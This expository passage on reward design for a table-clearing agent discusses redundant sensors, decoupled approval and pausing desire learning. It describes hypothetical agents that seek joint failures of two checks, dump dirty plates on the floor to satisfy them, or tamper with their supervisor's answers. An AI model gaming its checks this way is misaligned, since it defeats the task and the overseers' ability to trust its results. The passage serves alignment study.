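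A separate sensor can reveal a misreading that photographs don't. The engineer could put a scale under the table and give a reward only when the belief state indicates a clear table and the scale shows no extra weight. If each wrongly approves 5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly approve 0.25% of the time. An agent that searches for reward will look for cases where both fail together, so the real figure could be much higher. The agent could also satisfy both by putting the dirty plates on the floor. This is gaming, and preventing it requires a better description of the task.

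Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues tested with movable reward blocks, protects against an agent tampering with its supervisor's answers, but it doesn't help if the supervisor is wrong about the situation. A supervisor that knows there are plates on the table might score carrying them as 1 and stopping as 0. If a misread belief state makes it think the table is clear, the scores reverse. This error depends on which action the agent asks about, so it doesn't cancel out. The supervisor therefore still needs its own view of the table.

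Since no set of checks will catch every misreading, engineers may also want to prevent the agent from learning to exploit the ones that remain. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers pausing the process that fits an agent's desires to its rewards before the desires also start to fit the reward function's mistakes. He thinks stopping all such learning at a fixed time would be too crude, and pausing only some updates would have its own difficulties. An agent that stopped too early in learning what to want would keep any mistaken desires it had, much as a person with a phobia keeps a fear that later experience should have corrected.
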